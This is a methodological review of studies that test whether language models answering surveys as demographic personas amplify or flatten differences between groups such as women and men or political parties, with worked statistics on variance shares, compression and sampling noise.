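These ratios describe the average gap on a topic, not the gap on a single claim, and any uncertainty about the workers' gaps also applies to the ratios. If the true human gaps were 60% wider than measured, which the earlier interval for the divisive topics allows, the ratio for June 2023 would fall to about 1.7, and the ratios for the two later GPT-3.5 versions would be below 1.

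A ratio near 1 also doesn't show whether the gaps are on the right topics. The correlation between simulated and human gaps across the nine topics was about 0.75 for the June 2023 version but only about 0.1 for the November version, which produced wide gaps on US politics and the weather and almost none on immigration or LGBTQ issues. Correlations across nine topics are very imprecise. Still, a fact-checker who wanted to know which subjects divide women and men might have done better with the June version. Its gaps were far too wide, but shrinking them all by the same factor would have removed much of the error.

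### More recent models

No published study appears to have compared gendered harm ratings from a model released in 2025 or 2026 with ratings by real women and men. Several recent studies are similar, but each lacks part of the comparison.

Recent models still respond differently depending on the persona's gender. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave 300 false and 300 true headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact to four small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano). They told each model to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, and to choose one of three answers, such as calm, neutral or angry, on each of six emotional scales. They ran every prompt six times with the answers in different orders, and kept a response only if at least four runs agreed.

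The models mostly gave female personas more negative emotions than male ones. When false headlines were not labeled as false, GPT-5.4 mini gave women lower ratings than men on all six scales. But Nemotron's female personas were less angry than its male ones about true headlines, and Claude's were happier than its male ones when the prompt stated that a headline was false. The effect of race was more consistent, with Black personas getting more negative emotions than white ones in 82 of 84 significant comparisons.

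GPT-4 and Llama 3 show almost no gaps, but this therefore does not seem to be true of newer models in general, at least for emotional reactions. AlDahoul and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models' gaps are wider than those between real women and men. They also warn against treating the differences as evidence of how women and men react to misinformation. With 300 headlines per condition, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

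*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did collect human answers, though about toxic comments and not misinformation. At least 50 people from each group said whether they found each of 120 online comments toxic. Models including GPT-5.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek then estimated what percentage of women, or of men, would call a comment toxic. The models were forecasting a group's answers, whereas persona prompting has them answer as a member of the group.

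The models estimated the level of toxicity well, but a model can do that while giving the same figure for women and men. So Amin and colleagues also checked whether the estimated gap between the sexes matched the real gap from comment to comment. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5.1 when it was set to do a medium amount of reasoning before answering, and 0.20 when it was set to high. It was 0.27 for people estimating the views of their own sex and 0.35 for people estimating those of the other sex. GPT-5.1 and the human estimators did not differ significantly.

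Sampling noise probably lowers all of these correlations. With 50 women and 50 men, the gap on a comment that divides opinion evenly has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even perfect estimates would not correlate perfectly with the measured gaps. The results suggest that GPT-5.1 can partly predict which comments divide women and men, about as well as people can. They do not include the size of the estimated gaps, so they do not show whether the model amplifies or flattens them.

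Naming a gender may also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) asked two small models from 2024 to judge whether 7,958 tweets were sexist, and compared the answers with labels from three women and three men per tweet. Llama 3.1's answers correlated with the women's labels at 0.55 without a persona and at 0.34 when it answered as a woman. Its correlation with the men's labels fell from 0.52 to 0.38 when it answered as a man. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding the gender made almost no difference.

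Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *BeliefSim*, where they used language models to predict whether survey participants would believe true and false claims. The models were mostly small and older, but included Grok-4-Fast from 2025. On average, they predicted less accurately when told only one demographic characteristic of a participant than when told nothing. The characteristics included age, education and, in one of the two datasets, whether the person lived in a city, so the worse predictions may not be due to gender alone. Adding the group's typical answers to survey questions about values and beliefs improved the predictions, which suggests that the models needed information about the group's opinions beyond the demographic label.

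## Studies of how much group membership explains in human and simulated answers

Three studies from 2026 used questions about social and political attitudes to test newer models than those in the harm-rating experiments. All three found that attributes such as party, country and personal values predict simulated answers much better than human answers. Either amplification or compression (too little variety within groups) can produce this result.

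### The share of variance

The share of variance is the part of the total variation in answers that lies between groups:

share = variance between group averages / (variance between group averages + variance within groups)

The share of variance in answers that group membership explains is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if answers differ between groups but never within them. Statisticians call it eta-squared for a single grouping, such as sex, and R² when a regression uses several attributes at once.

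With equal numbers of women and men, each sex's average lies half a gap from the overall average, so the variance between them is the gap squared divided by 4. If the gap is 0.2 and answers within each sex have a standard deviation of 1, gender accounts for 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1% of the variance. Different kinds of simulation can raise that share:

| | Gap | Standard deviation within each sex | Share of variance |
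|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 1 | 1% |
| Model with compressed answers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Model with an amplified gap | 0.67 | 1 | 10% |
| Model with one fixed answer per sex | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

The model with compressed answers reproduces the human gap exactly, yet gender explains ten times as much of the variance in its answers as in people's. Gender explains the same share in the model with an amplified gap, where the gap is more than three times too wide. We therefore cannot tell from the share alone whether a model has amplified the gap or compressed the answers. Even without compression, the share exaggerates how much wider the gap is, because it grows roughly with the square of the gap.

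### How much attributes explain

Chen and colleagues gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. One US question was whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman takes care of the home. Political views account for about 10% of the variance in people's answers, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For the question on confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

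These are extreme cases. For a typical pairing of question and grouping, the share explained by group membership was higher for the models than for humans by 3 to 10 percentage points in the US data and by 3 to 14 points in the international data, leaving out one model that mostly returned unusable answers under one of the prompts. The US figures rest on only three questions, because the other seven have no ordered answer scale.

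Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the smaller differences. Chen and colleagues calculated the human shares from tens of thousands of respondents but the models' shares from about 100 profiles per question. Even if groups do not differ, chance separates their averages, and the expected share is

(number of groups − 1) / (number of respondents − 1)

With 100 respondents, chance alone would give the two sexes a share of 1% and seven categories of political views a share of 6%. If the analysis kept all 63 countries, with about 91 respondents per question, chance alone would give country a share of 69%. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the same respondents, which does not remove this bias. For gender roles, subtracting the share expected by chance would still leave 57% to 67%, so chance cannot explain that result.

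*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), a larger study, avoids the problem by comparing human and simulated answers for the same people. It simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The prompts gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each person's country, answers to 21 items on personal values, and nine other characteristics, including age, gender and education. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. A regression on these 31 attributes explained 19% of the variance in human answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. These figures come from predicting the answers of people not used to fit the regression, so chance patterns did not inflate them.

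Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, focused on political party. Their profiles stated age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B on three US surveys and GPT-6.1 Sol on one of them. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in simulated answers as in human ones. The ratio was highest for GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest and most capable model.

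### Separating wider gaps from compressed answers

Bang and colleagues also report the components of this measure, which show what produced the larger shares. All figures in the table are ratios to the human value.

| Model | Survey | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Policy opinions, online sample | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| Qwen | General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
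| Qwen | Federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| Gemma | Policy opinions, online sample | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| Gemma | General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Gemma | Federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Policy opinions, online sample | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

The models amplified the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 40% to 120% and reduced the variation in answers within each party. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the wider gap multiplied the ratio of between-party to within-party variance by about 5, and the reduced variation within parties multiplied it by about 6. The two effects contributed about equally for Gemma, while most of the increase for Qwen came from the wider gap.

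Bang and colleagues tested a common remedy, an instruction telling the model that real people often hold mixed views that do not follow a party line. GPT-6.1 Sol's party gap fell from 2.23 to 1.65 times the human gap. But its answers within each party became even more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 0.41 to 0.33 of the human value, so the share of variance explained by party only fell from 7.6 to 6.7 times the human figure. A researcher who looked only at this share would conclude that the instruction had achieved very little, even though it substantially narrowed the party gap.

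Suchecki and Florès deal with compression by dividing the variance that attributes explain in a model's answers by the total variance of the human answers, not of the model's own. In the example with a gap of 0.2, this gives 1% for the compressed model, the same as for people, and 11% for the model with an amplified gap. Their results, averaged over the 15 questions, are:

| In units of human variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
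|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The attributes explain 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in human ones, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. In standard deviations, which are easier to compare with gaps, the differences between profiles are about 1.8 times as large as among people for Gemini and 1.6 times as large for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's R² is higher than Gemini's only because its answers vary less overall.

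The results behind these averages vary widely by question. On whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, the explained variance is 1.22 for both models, so the differences between profiles exceed all the variation among real people. On interest in politics, the explained variance is 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.21 for people.

Careless survey answers add variation that no attribute can explain, which lowers the human R² and could make people look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, on a typical question, error would have to make up over 75% of the variance in people's answers to explain the whole difference between them and GPT-5-mini. The ratios of 3.2 and 2.4 do not depend on such errors, because both sides are divided by the same human variance. They do depend on errors in the recorded attributes. Someone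 who misreports how much they care about nature still answers climate questions according to their real views, while the model's answers are based on the recorded value. The error therefore weakens the link between values and answers only among people. This problem does not affect gender and country, which surveys record almost without error.

Chen and colleagues also measured gaps separately, but their measure gives only partial protection. They calculated the percentage of each group's answers at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest group's percentage from the highest's. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human one in the US data and 2.5 times in the international data. The other models' medians were mostly between two and four times the human one. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of US cases and 72% of international ones.

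Compression can widen such a gap even when the group averages are correct. Suppose answers are normally distributed and the cut-off for the high end lies halfway between the averages of women and men. If the averages differ by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1, 54% of one sex and 46% of the other lie above the cut-off, a difference of 8 points. If the standard deviation falls to 0.3, the shares become 63% and 37%, a difference of 26 points. Chen and colleagues would call this a "spurious split", a difference of at most 10 points among people that becomes at least 25 in the model. They found such splits in 28% of international cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for other models. The most striking split was on whether the government should provide for everyone, where education levels differed by under 5 points among people and by 74 in the model. Even a difference that large could occur if the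 model answered 5 for some education levels and 6 for others on the 10-point scale, with the cut-off between them.

Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups. With seven groups of 14 respondents and a true figure of 20% in each, chance would typically put the highest and lowest almost 30 points apart. The two- to fourfold inflation therefore probably overstates how far the models' group averages differ.

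The study's better evidence of real amplification comes from a second prompt, which asked for the probability of each answer. With this prompt, Sonnet's overall distribution of answers to the US questions was very close to the human one, so its total variance must have been similar. But the share of variance explained by group membership was still typically 10 points too high, which is hard to account for without wider group differences.

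### Results for gender

None of the three studies reports a gender gap. Chen and colleagues list sex among their groupings but do not report results for it separately, and Bang and colleagues include gender in the profile but analyse only party.

Suchecki and Florès provide indirect evidence by dividing the explained variance among the 31 attributes. They added the attributes to the regression in many orders and averaged each one's contribution. In the human answers, gender was one of the three most important attributes on three questions: interest in politics (2.2% of the total variance), religiosity (1.2%) and worry about climate change (0.7%). The largest of these corresponds to a gap of only about 0.3 standard deviations between men and women.

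Gender was not among the top three attributes for either model on any question. On interest in politics, the third most important attribute contributed 0.007 for Gemini and 0.004 for GPT-5-mini. Gender contributed no more than that, so both models flattened the gender gap to at most about half its human size. This question is unusual, though, because Gemini answered "quite interested" 80% of the time and GPT-5-mini 89%, compared with 33% of people. On religiosity and climate worry, the models' third attribute contributed more than gender did among people, so the simulated gender gaps could be wider or narrower than the human ones.

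The amplified party gaps are therefore weak evidence about gender. The amount of other information in the persona may also matter. For each question, Suchecki and Florès removed the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers and asked it again. The model then relied more heavily on the remaining 28 attributes, and the variance they explained rose from 0.184 to 0.230 in human units. A persona that states only gender, as in the harm-rating experiments, might similarly produce a wider gender gap than one that also describes the person's values, but nobody has tested this.

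### Typical answers and predicted means

Chen and colleagues, and Suchecki and Florès, propose similar explanations for these results. They suggest that a model asked to answer as a particular kind of person gives the answer that seems typical of such people, whereas a real person with the same profile may answer quite differently. This would account for the compression, and it fits a test in which GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for 1,000 of the profiles. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the attributes leave unexplained.

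A statistical prediction lacks individual variation for the same reason. MRP produces a single figure for, say, women over 65 in Ohio who have a degree, although these women disagree with one another. In a table of such predictions, the attributes account for 100% of the variance, even if every difference between groups is correct. A high share is therefore an error in a set of simulated people but not in a prediction. To simulate people from predicted means, a statistician would have to add the individual variation back.

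Typical answers preserve the gap between groups if "typical" means each group's mean, but they can amplify or erase it if "typical" means each group's most common answer. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men agree with a statement. Predicting the means keeps the 10-point gap. A model that always gave each sex's most common answer would have every woman agree and every man disagree, a gap of 100 points. If 70% of women and 60% of men agreed, the same model would have everyone agree, and the gap would disappear.

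Suchecki and Florès tested how closely the models' answers resemble a predicted mean. They used their regression to predict each person's answer from the 31 attributes, then correlated these predictions with the simulated answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, higher than the 0.44 for people's real answers, which include all their individual variation. A model that gave the predicted mean would have a correlation of 1. Randomness between runs explains little of the shortfall, since correcting for it would raise GPT-5-mini's correlation only to about 0.60.

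They also measured the mean squared distance from the prediction. After they removed each model's average error on each question, it was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.81 for people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gave everyone the overall average would have a distance of about 0.2. Without that adjustment, the distances were 0.83 and 0.77, about the same as for people, because the models' averages were typically off by almost half a standard deviation.

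The most important difference between the simulated answers and a predicted mean is their spread. The regression's predictions have a variance of about 0.2 in human units, while the simulated answers have variances of 0.87 and 0.62. The simulated answers are therefore far too spread out to be best guesses about people. Their correlations with the matched people's answers (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini) imply a slope of about 0.3 when human answers are plotted against simulated ones. Averaging repeated runs would raise GPT-5-mini's slope to about 0.4, still well below the value of about 1 for a good prediction.

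A regression learns from human answers how much each attribute matters, and its predictions stay close to the overall average when the attributes predict little. The models seem to rely on attributes that are similar in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, how much someone cares about nature accounts for 25% of the explained variance among people, but 54% in Gemini's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. Country matters most among people on this question, but has no obvious connection to it. On whether the government should reduce income differences, all 31 attributes together explain only 9% of the variance in human answers, so a mean predicted from them would hardly vary between profiles. The models' answers still vary with the profile about four times as much as people's do.

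The resemblance also depends on the subject. On life satisfaction, GPT-5-mini's answers had nearly the right average and a correlation of 0.84 with the predicted mean, but on the World Values Survey questions, the models often failed to give even the most common answer for a profile. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. The table correctly predicted 39% of individual answers, while the models predicted 17% to 25% when asked for a single answer. On the US questions, the best model only matched the table.

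Restoring individual variation can also narrow the gaps. Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person lasting characteristics drawn at random, such as an interest in politics, values and some views that differ from their party's. They also made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the overall distribution of answers to match the human one. When ordinary personas' answers were adjusted in the same way, the party gap was 1.60 times the human one for Qwen and 1.94 times for Gemma. With the new personas, these ratios fell to 1.12 and 1.15.

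Making the model's output more random is a poor substitute for giving personas lasting characteristics, because people's views are fairly stable. When people in the survey on policy opinions answered the same questions ten days later, 8% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. With Qwen, answers switched sides 15% to 18% of the time in the variants that relied on more randomness, diversity instructions or invented life stories, and 7% of the time for the personas with lasting characteristics.

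## Studies of the size and direction of simulated group differences

Simulated party gaps are 40% to 120% too wide, but the broadest direct test, which left party out, found that language models understate group differences. In *Necessary for What?*, Aspen Wang, Yen Yu Shan and Lun-Wei Ku had models complete two US surveys as people who had already answered them. The typical simulated difference between two groups was about a fifth of the human one.

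### A regression as the yardstick

The first survey was a 2019 wave of Pew's panel about economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions. The second was the US part of the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), about national identity and trust in institutions, with 1,513 respondents and 27 questions. For each question, a model received 15 facts about a respondent, such as sex, age, race, religion and income, and the respondent's answers to eight other questions. The researchers ran eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on only the Pew survey. They recorded the probability of every possible answer instead of collecting one answer per person, and averaged these probabilities over each group.

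They then compared pairs of groups, such as Catholics and atheists, on the share of people who chose one side of the scale. They kept a pair only if the human shares differed by at least 5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, which left 1,281 differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP. They divided each simulated difference by the human difference, so the ratio was negative when the simulation reversed the direction. For the model in the middle of the ranking, the median ratio was 0.21 in both surveys.

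Wang, Shan and Ku also fitted a regression that used the same 15 facts and eight answers. It predicted each person's answer from how other respondents had answered the same question. Its median ratios were 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the ISSP.

This regression is a form of partial pooling because it has a penalty on the squared size of its coefficients. Without the penalty, a logistic regression with a coefficient for each group would reproduce every group's share almost exactly, including the sampling noise. The penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero and so pulls the groups together. In the simplest case, a penalty of λ multiplies the distance between the average of a group with n respondents and the common value by

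n / (n + λ)

The pooling weight A / (A + V) gives the same result as the penalty λ if λ equals the variance of individual answers divided by A. Using a stronger penalty amounts to assuming that groups differ less.

Unlike MRP, the method applies one penalty to all the coefficients for a question, including the one for sex, which MRP often leaves unshrunk. The researchers chose the penalty by testing how well it predicted the answers of people left out of the fit, instead of estimating the variance between groups as MRP does. The comparison is still the closest existing test of partial pooling as a standard for simulated gaps, because it checks both kinds of estimate, made from the same inputs, against human answers for more than 2,500 group differences.

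The regression learned from about 800 people's answers to each Pew question and 1,200 people's answers to each ISSP question, while the language models were given no answers to the question they had to complete. This large advantage would matter if the aim were to compare accuracy, but a benchmark for how far groups differ should be based on human answers.

### Why a perfect simulator would score below 1

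Keeping only large and statistically clear differences makes the human differences look larger than they are. For example, if two groups truly differ by 10 points on a question that divides opinion evenly, the difference between samples of 200 people from each group has a standard error of 5 points. It is significant only if it is at least 9.8 points, which happens about half the time, and the significant differences average 13.9 points. A simulator that correctly gave a 10-point difference every time would therefore have a median ratio of simulated to human difference of about 0.75. If the true difference were 20 points, nearly every sample would pass, and the ratio for a correct simulator would be about 0.99.

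Partial pooling also provides a rough correction for this effect. The pooled estimate is the best guess of the true difference given the raw one, even after a researcher discards the small raw differences. If the regression shrinks by the right amount, the true differences are typically about 0.74 times the raw ones in the Pew survey and 0.55 times in the ISSP. A perfect simulator would then score roughly the same as the regression, rather than 1. By this measure, the middle-ranked model kept about 28% of the true differences in the Pew survey and 38% in the ISSP.

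For the best models, the correction changes the conclusion:

| Model | Pew: ratio to human | Pew: relative to regression | ISSP: ratio to human | ISSP: relative to regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.64 | 0.87 | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.71 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
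| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Gemma 4 31B seems to flatten group differences when compared with the raw human figures, but in both surveys its differences are about 15% larger than the pooled estimates from the regression. This is weak evidence of amplification, because the regression may shrink the human differences too much. The researchers chose its penalty to predict individuals, and preferred the stronger penalty when two did equally well. If the regression does shrink too much, Gemma's differences could be about the right size.

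Selection cannot explain why the middle-ranked model flattened differences. The model reproduced only 34% of attitude differences of 20 points or more, compared with 94% for the regression. Differences that large are well beyond sampling noise except in the smallest groups. A difference counts as reproduced if the simulated difference is in the right direction and passes the same tests of size and significance.

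### Circumstances, attitudes and reversed differences

The models did much better on people's circumstances than on their opinions. Wang, Shan and Ku divided the Pew questions by their wording into 15 about circumstances, such as savings, debts and worries about bills, and 48 about attitudes, such as what the government should provide. The middle-ranked model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. Averaged over the eleven open-weight models, the results for each attribute were:

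| Attribute | Circumstances: reproduced | Attitudes: reproduced | Attitudes: reversed | Attitudes: reproduced by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 2% | 86% |
| Income | 83% | 42% | 9% | 83% |
| Education | 84% | 28% | 9% | 75% |
| Marital status | 71% | 27% | 5% | 80% |
| Age | 59% | 23% | 13% | 82% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 6% | 80% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 9% | 77% |

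The split was exploratory and prompted by the results for race, but the same pattern appears for all seven attributes. Income predicts whether a person owns shares well, but predicts what they think causes inequality much less well, because people with the same income disagree about the causes.

Some of the reversed differences were large. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. In the ISSP, Americans of Mexican origin attached more importance than those of English origin to American ancestry as a part of being truly American, but six models predicted the opposite. The regression reversed none of the differences in either survey, so the right direction was present in the human data, and the models'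 associations with these groups were probably wrong.

A median ratio near zero can mean either very narrow gaps or gaps in opposite directions that offset one another. OLMo 3 7B and Mistral 7B had similar ratios in the Pew survey, 0.02 and 0.04. But OLMo reversed about 25% of the human differences, compared with only 3% for Mistral, which made groups look alike. Reversals are the worse error for anyone who wants to know which group is more worried.

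### What happens when people get someone else's profile

The models had both a demographic profile and eight real answers, so the simulated group differences could have come from either. To find out which, Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models each respondent's eight answers with the profile of a randomly chosen respondent. They then grouped the results both by the profile in the prompt and by the real attributes of the respondent who gave the answers.

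The simulated differences mostly followed the assigned profiles rather than respondents' real attributes. In the human data, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the middle-ranked model, the gap between these income groups was 51 points when respondents were grouped by assigned income and 2 points when they were grouped by real income. Across all attributes, grouping by assigned profile reproduced 36% of the human differences in the Pew survey and 25% in the ISSP, while grouping by real attributes reproduced 12% in both.

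A model can therefore reproduce known group differences, a common check on synthetic panels, without using much information about the people in the panel. The regression also followed the assigned profile, but it relied more on the respondents' own answers, reproducing 27% and 15% of the differences when the researchers grouped people by their real attributes. The results also show that detailed simulations have a similar weakness to persona prompts. Even with eight real answers in the prompt, the gap between women and men may depend mainly on what the model associates with the words "female" and "male".

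The study does not establish this for gender, because it reports no separate result for sex. Each question provides only one comparison between women and men, so the 15 questions about circumstances could not supply the 20 differences the researchers required for each row of their breakdown. Gender gaps are also often too small to pass the selection rule. With 500 women and 500 men, a gap on an evenly divided question has to reach about 6.2 points to be significant. Neumann and colleagues started from four gender gaps on policy in the American National Election Studies, and only those on abortion and transgender rights were wider than that.

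### Direction in a South Korean study

A model that gets the size of a gap wrong can still be useful if it correctly predicts which group is more in favour. Jang, Min and colleagues tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) before having simulated citizens debate one another. They created 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had each choose between two positions on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The human answers came from national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people.

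GPT-6 Sol matched the direction of the human difference in 49 of 110 comparisons between groups, reversed it in 51, and showed no difference in the other 10. None of the six models matched the direction in more than half of the comparisons, and the worst matched it in 29.

Noise in the surveys accounts for some of the mismatches. In 71 of the comparisons, the human groups differed by 5 points or less. With 600 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the surveys may have the direction wrong in many of these cases. The 39 larger differences are a better test, and GPT-6 Sol matched 14 of them and reversed 19. This is no better than guessing, but it is not good evidence that the model systematically reverses differences, because the numbers are small and many of the comparisons share a question or a group.

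The personas' answers were also often too one-sided for groups to differ much. All 640 personas took the same side on a question about balancing work and family, where people split 61% to 39%. On six of the eight questions, at least one group of personas was almost unanimous. The personas were no more accurate on the question that divided them most, whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties or on voluntary efforts. Personas aged 60 and over supported penalties least, at 32%, but 53% of real people that age supported them, slightly more than the 49% of people aged 19 to 29.

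At most eight of the 110 comparisons are between women and men, so the overall result says little about gender.

### Wider gaps between parties

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), found that models strongly amplified differences between political parties. The study used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, and gave the models each respondent's demographic characteristics and political leanings. The models relied heavily on party and used other characteristics much less accurately.

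The draft's most detailed results are for GPT-3.5. Its estimates of support for a policy missed by an average of 10 points for the whole sample of 17,673 people, but by 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, the party errors average about 21 points, twice the whole-sample error, so the errors for different parties must often have run in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. GPT-3.5 therefore got the differences between parties wrong as well as overall support.

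Shor and colleagues also used all 30 answers to place real and simulated people on a single scale from liberal to conservative. In 26 of 27 models, Democrats and Republicans were further apart than in reality, and in the median model they were about three times as far apart. The scale probably overstates how much wider the models' gaps are on a typical question. It treats consistently one-sided answers as a sign of an extreme position, so compression within each party also pushes the parties apart. For example, if a model makes every Republican give the typical Republican answer to all 30 questions, all of its Republicans will seem extreme.

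GPT-3.5's error depended far more on a respondent's party than on their sex. Among Democrats, the model missed on average by 18 points for women and 17 for men, and among Republicans by 31 and 28. These averages ignore the direction of each error, so they do not show whether the model widened or narrowed the gender gap.

GPT-3.5's average error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29 for the 4,156 white Republicans, so the model did badly on Republicans in general. These results do not support the draft's argument that models do badly on rare groups, which uses Black Republicans as an example.

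### How much subgroup error is sampling noise

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. In 2025 it compared 1,500 people with 1,500 simulated respondents, as Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism. Its prompts stated party, ideology, age, sex, race, education, income and place. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an average error of about 8 points for core demographic subgroups. It also quotes errors as large as 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and as large as 30 for Pacific Islanders.

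Sampling noise explains very different shares of these errors. The table gives the average error that chance alone would produce in a human subgroup on an evenly divided question:

| People in the subgroup | Standard error | Average error from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 750 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

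Pacific Islanders make up well under 1% of the US population, so a representative sample of 1,500 would include only a few. With five people, an error of 30 points from sampling alone is not unusual. The same sample would include somewhat fewer than 200 Black respondents. For a group that size, 15 points is about four standard errors, so most of that error must come from the model.

The average error of 8 points is also mostly real, unless the subgroups were very small. As with gaps, the noise has to be subtracted from the squared errors. If the errors were normally distributed, this would lower the average from 8 points to about 7.5 with 200 people in each subgroup, or to about 5.7 with 50. Chance alone would produce an average of 8 only if the typical subgroup had about 25 people.

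A model can have a real error in every subgroup and still get the difference between groups right. If it overstates disapproval of Trump by 8 points among both women and men, its gender gap is still exactly correct. According to the passage that FlowingData quotes, even Verasight's best model overstated disapproval overall, so some of the subgroup error was probably a shift that affected everyone. A model can also get averages about right and group differences wrong. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an earlier study, found that ChatGPT's average opinions looked remarkably similar to those of real voters, but that regressions of the simulated opinions on demographic attributes would often have misled a researcher.

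Researchers at Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of panel members by prompting models with each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. Smith reports that these twins tended to exaggerate differences between subgroups. Noise in the human sample is unlikely to explain this, because it usually widens the human differences. Pew's work depends on interviewing people, and Pew says it has tested AI respondents only for experimental learning, not for its reporting.

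### Why some studies find amplification and others flattening

In the same year, Pew and *Necessary for What?* reached opposite conclusions about simulated Americans. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement, and some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others.

The choice of model strongly affects the results, but it does not explain why studies conflict. In *Necessary for What?*, median ratios ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models on the same surveys, and the larger model had the higher ratio in each of the five families tested at two sizes. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B had ratios below 1 in that paper, but models of similar size from the same two families widened party gaps in the tests by Bang and colleagues.

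Earlier answers in the prompt do not explain the conflict either, because both Pew's twins and the models in *Necessary for What?* had them. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed the eight answers for seven of the models, the share of human differences that the typical model reproduced fell only from 42% to 40% in the Pew survey and from 35% to 34% in the ISSP. Adding many more answers may not help either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins captured some relative differences between people but not their individual judgments, and Wang, Shan and Ku note that twins given hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only demographics.

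A more likely explanation is that Pew collected one answer per respondent, while *Necessary for What?* used probabilities. Suppose a model's probability of agreement averages 52% among women and 48% among men, and varies within each sex with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap is 4 points. If each simulated person instead gives the more likely answer, 58% of women and 42% of men agree, and the gap becomes 16 points. If the human gap is 10 points, the same model flattens the difference when measured by probabilities and amplifies it when measured by single answers. When most women and most men lean the same way, using single answers makes nearly everyone respond alike, which resembles Pew's other finding that some answers looked almost universal.

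Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that collecting single answers could enlarge the small differences they found, but they did not test this. Single answers are unlikely to explain all the amplification. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for probabilities, group membership still explained too much of the variance. If answers are drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, the expected gap between groups does not change. In the South Korean study, adding randomness only reduced the number of matching directions from 49 to 44.

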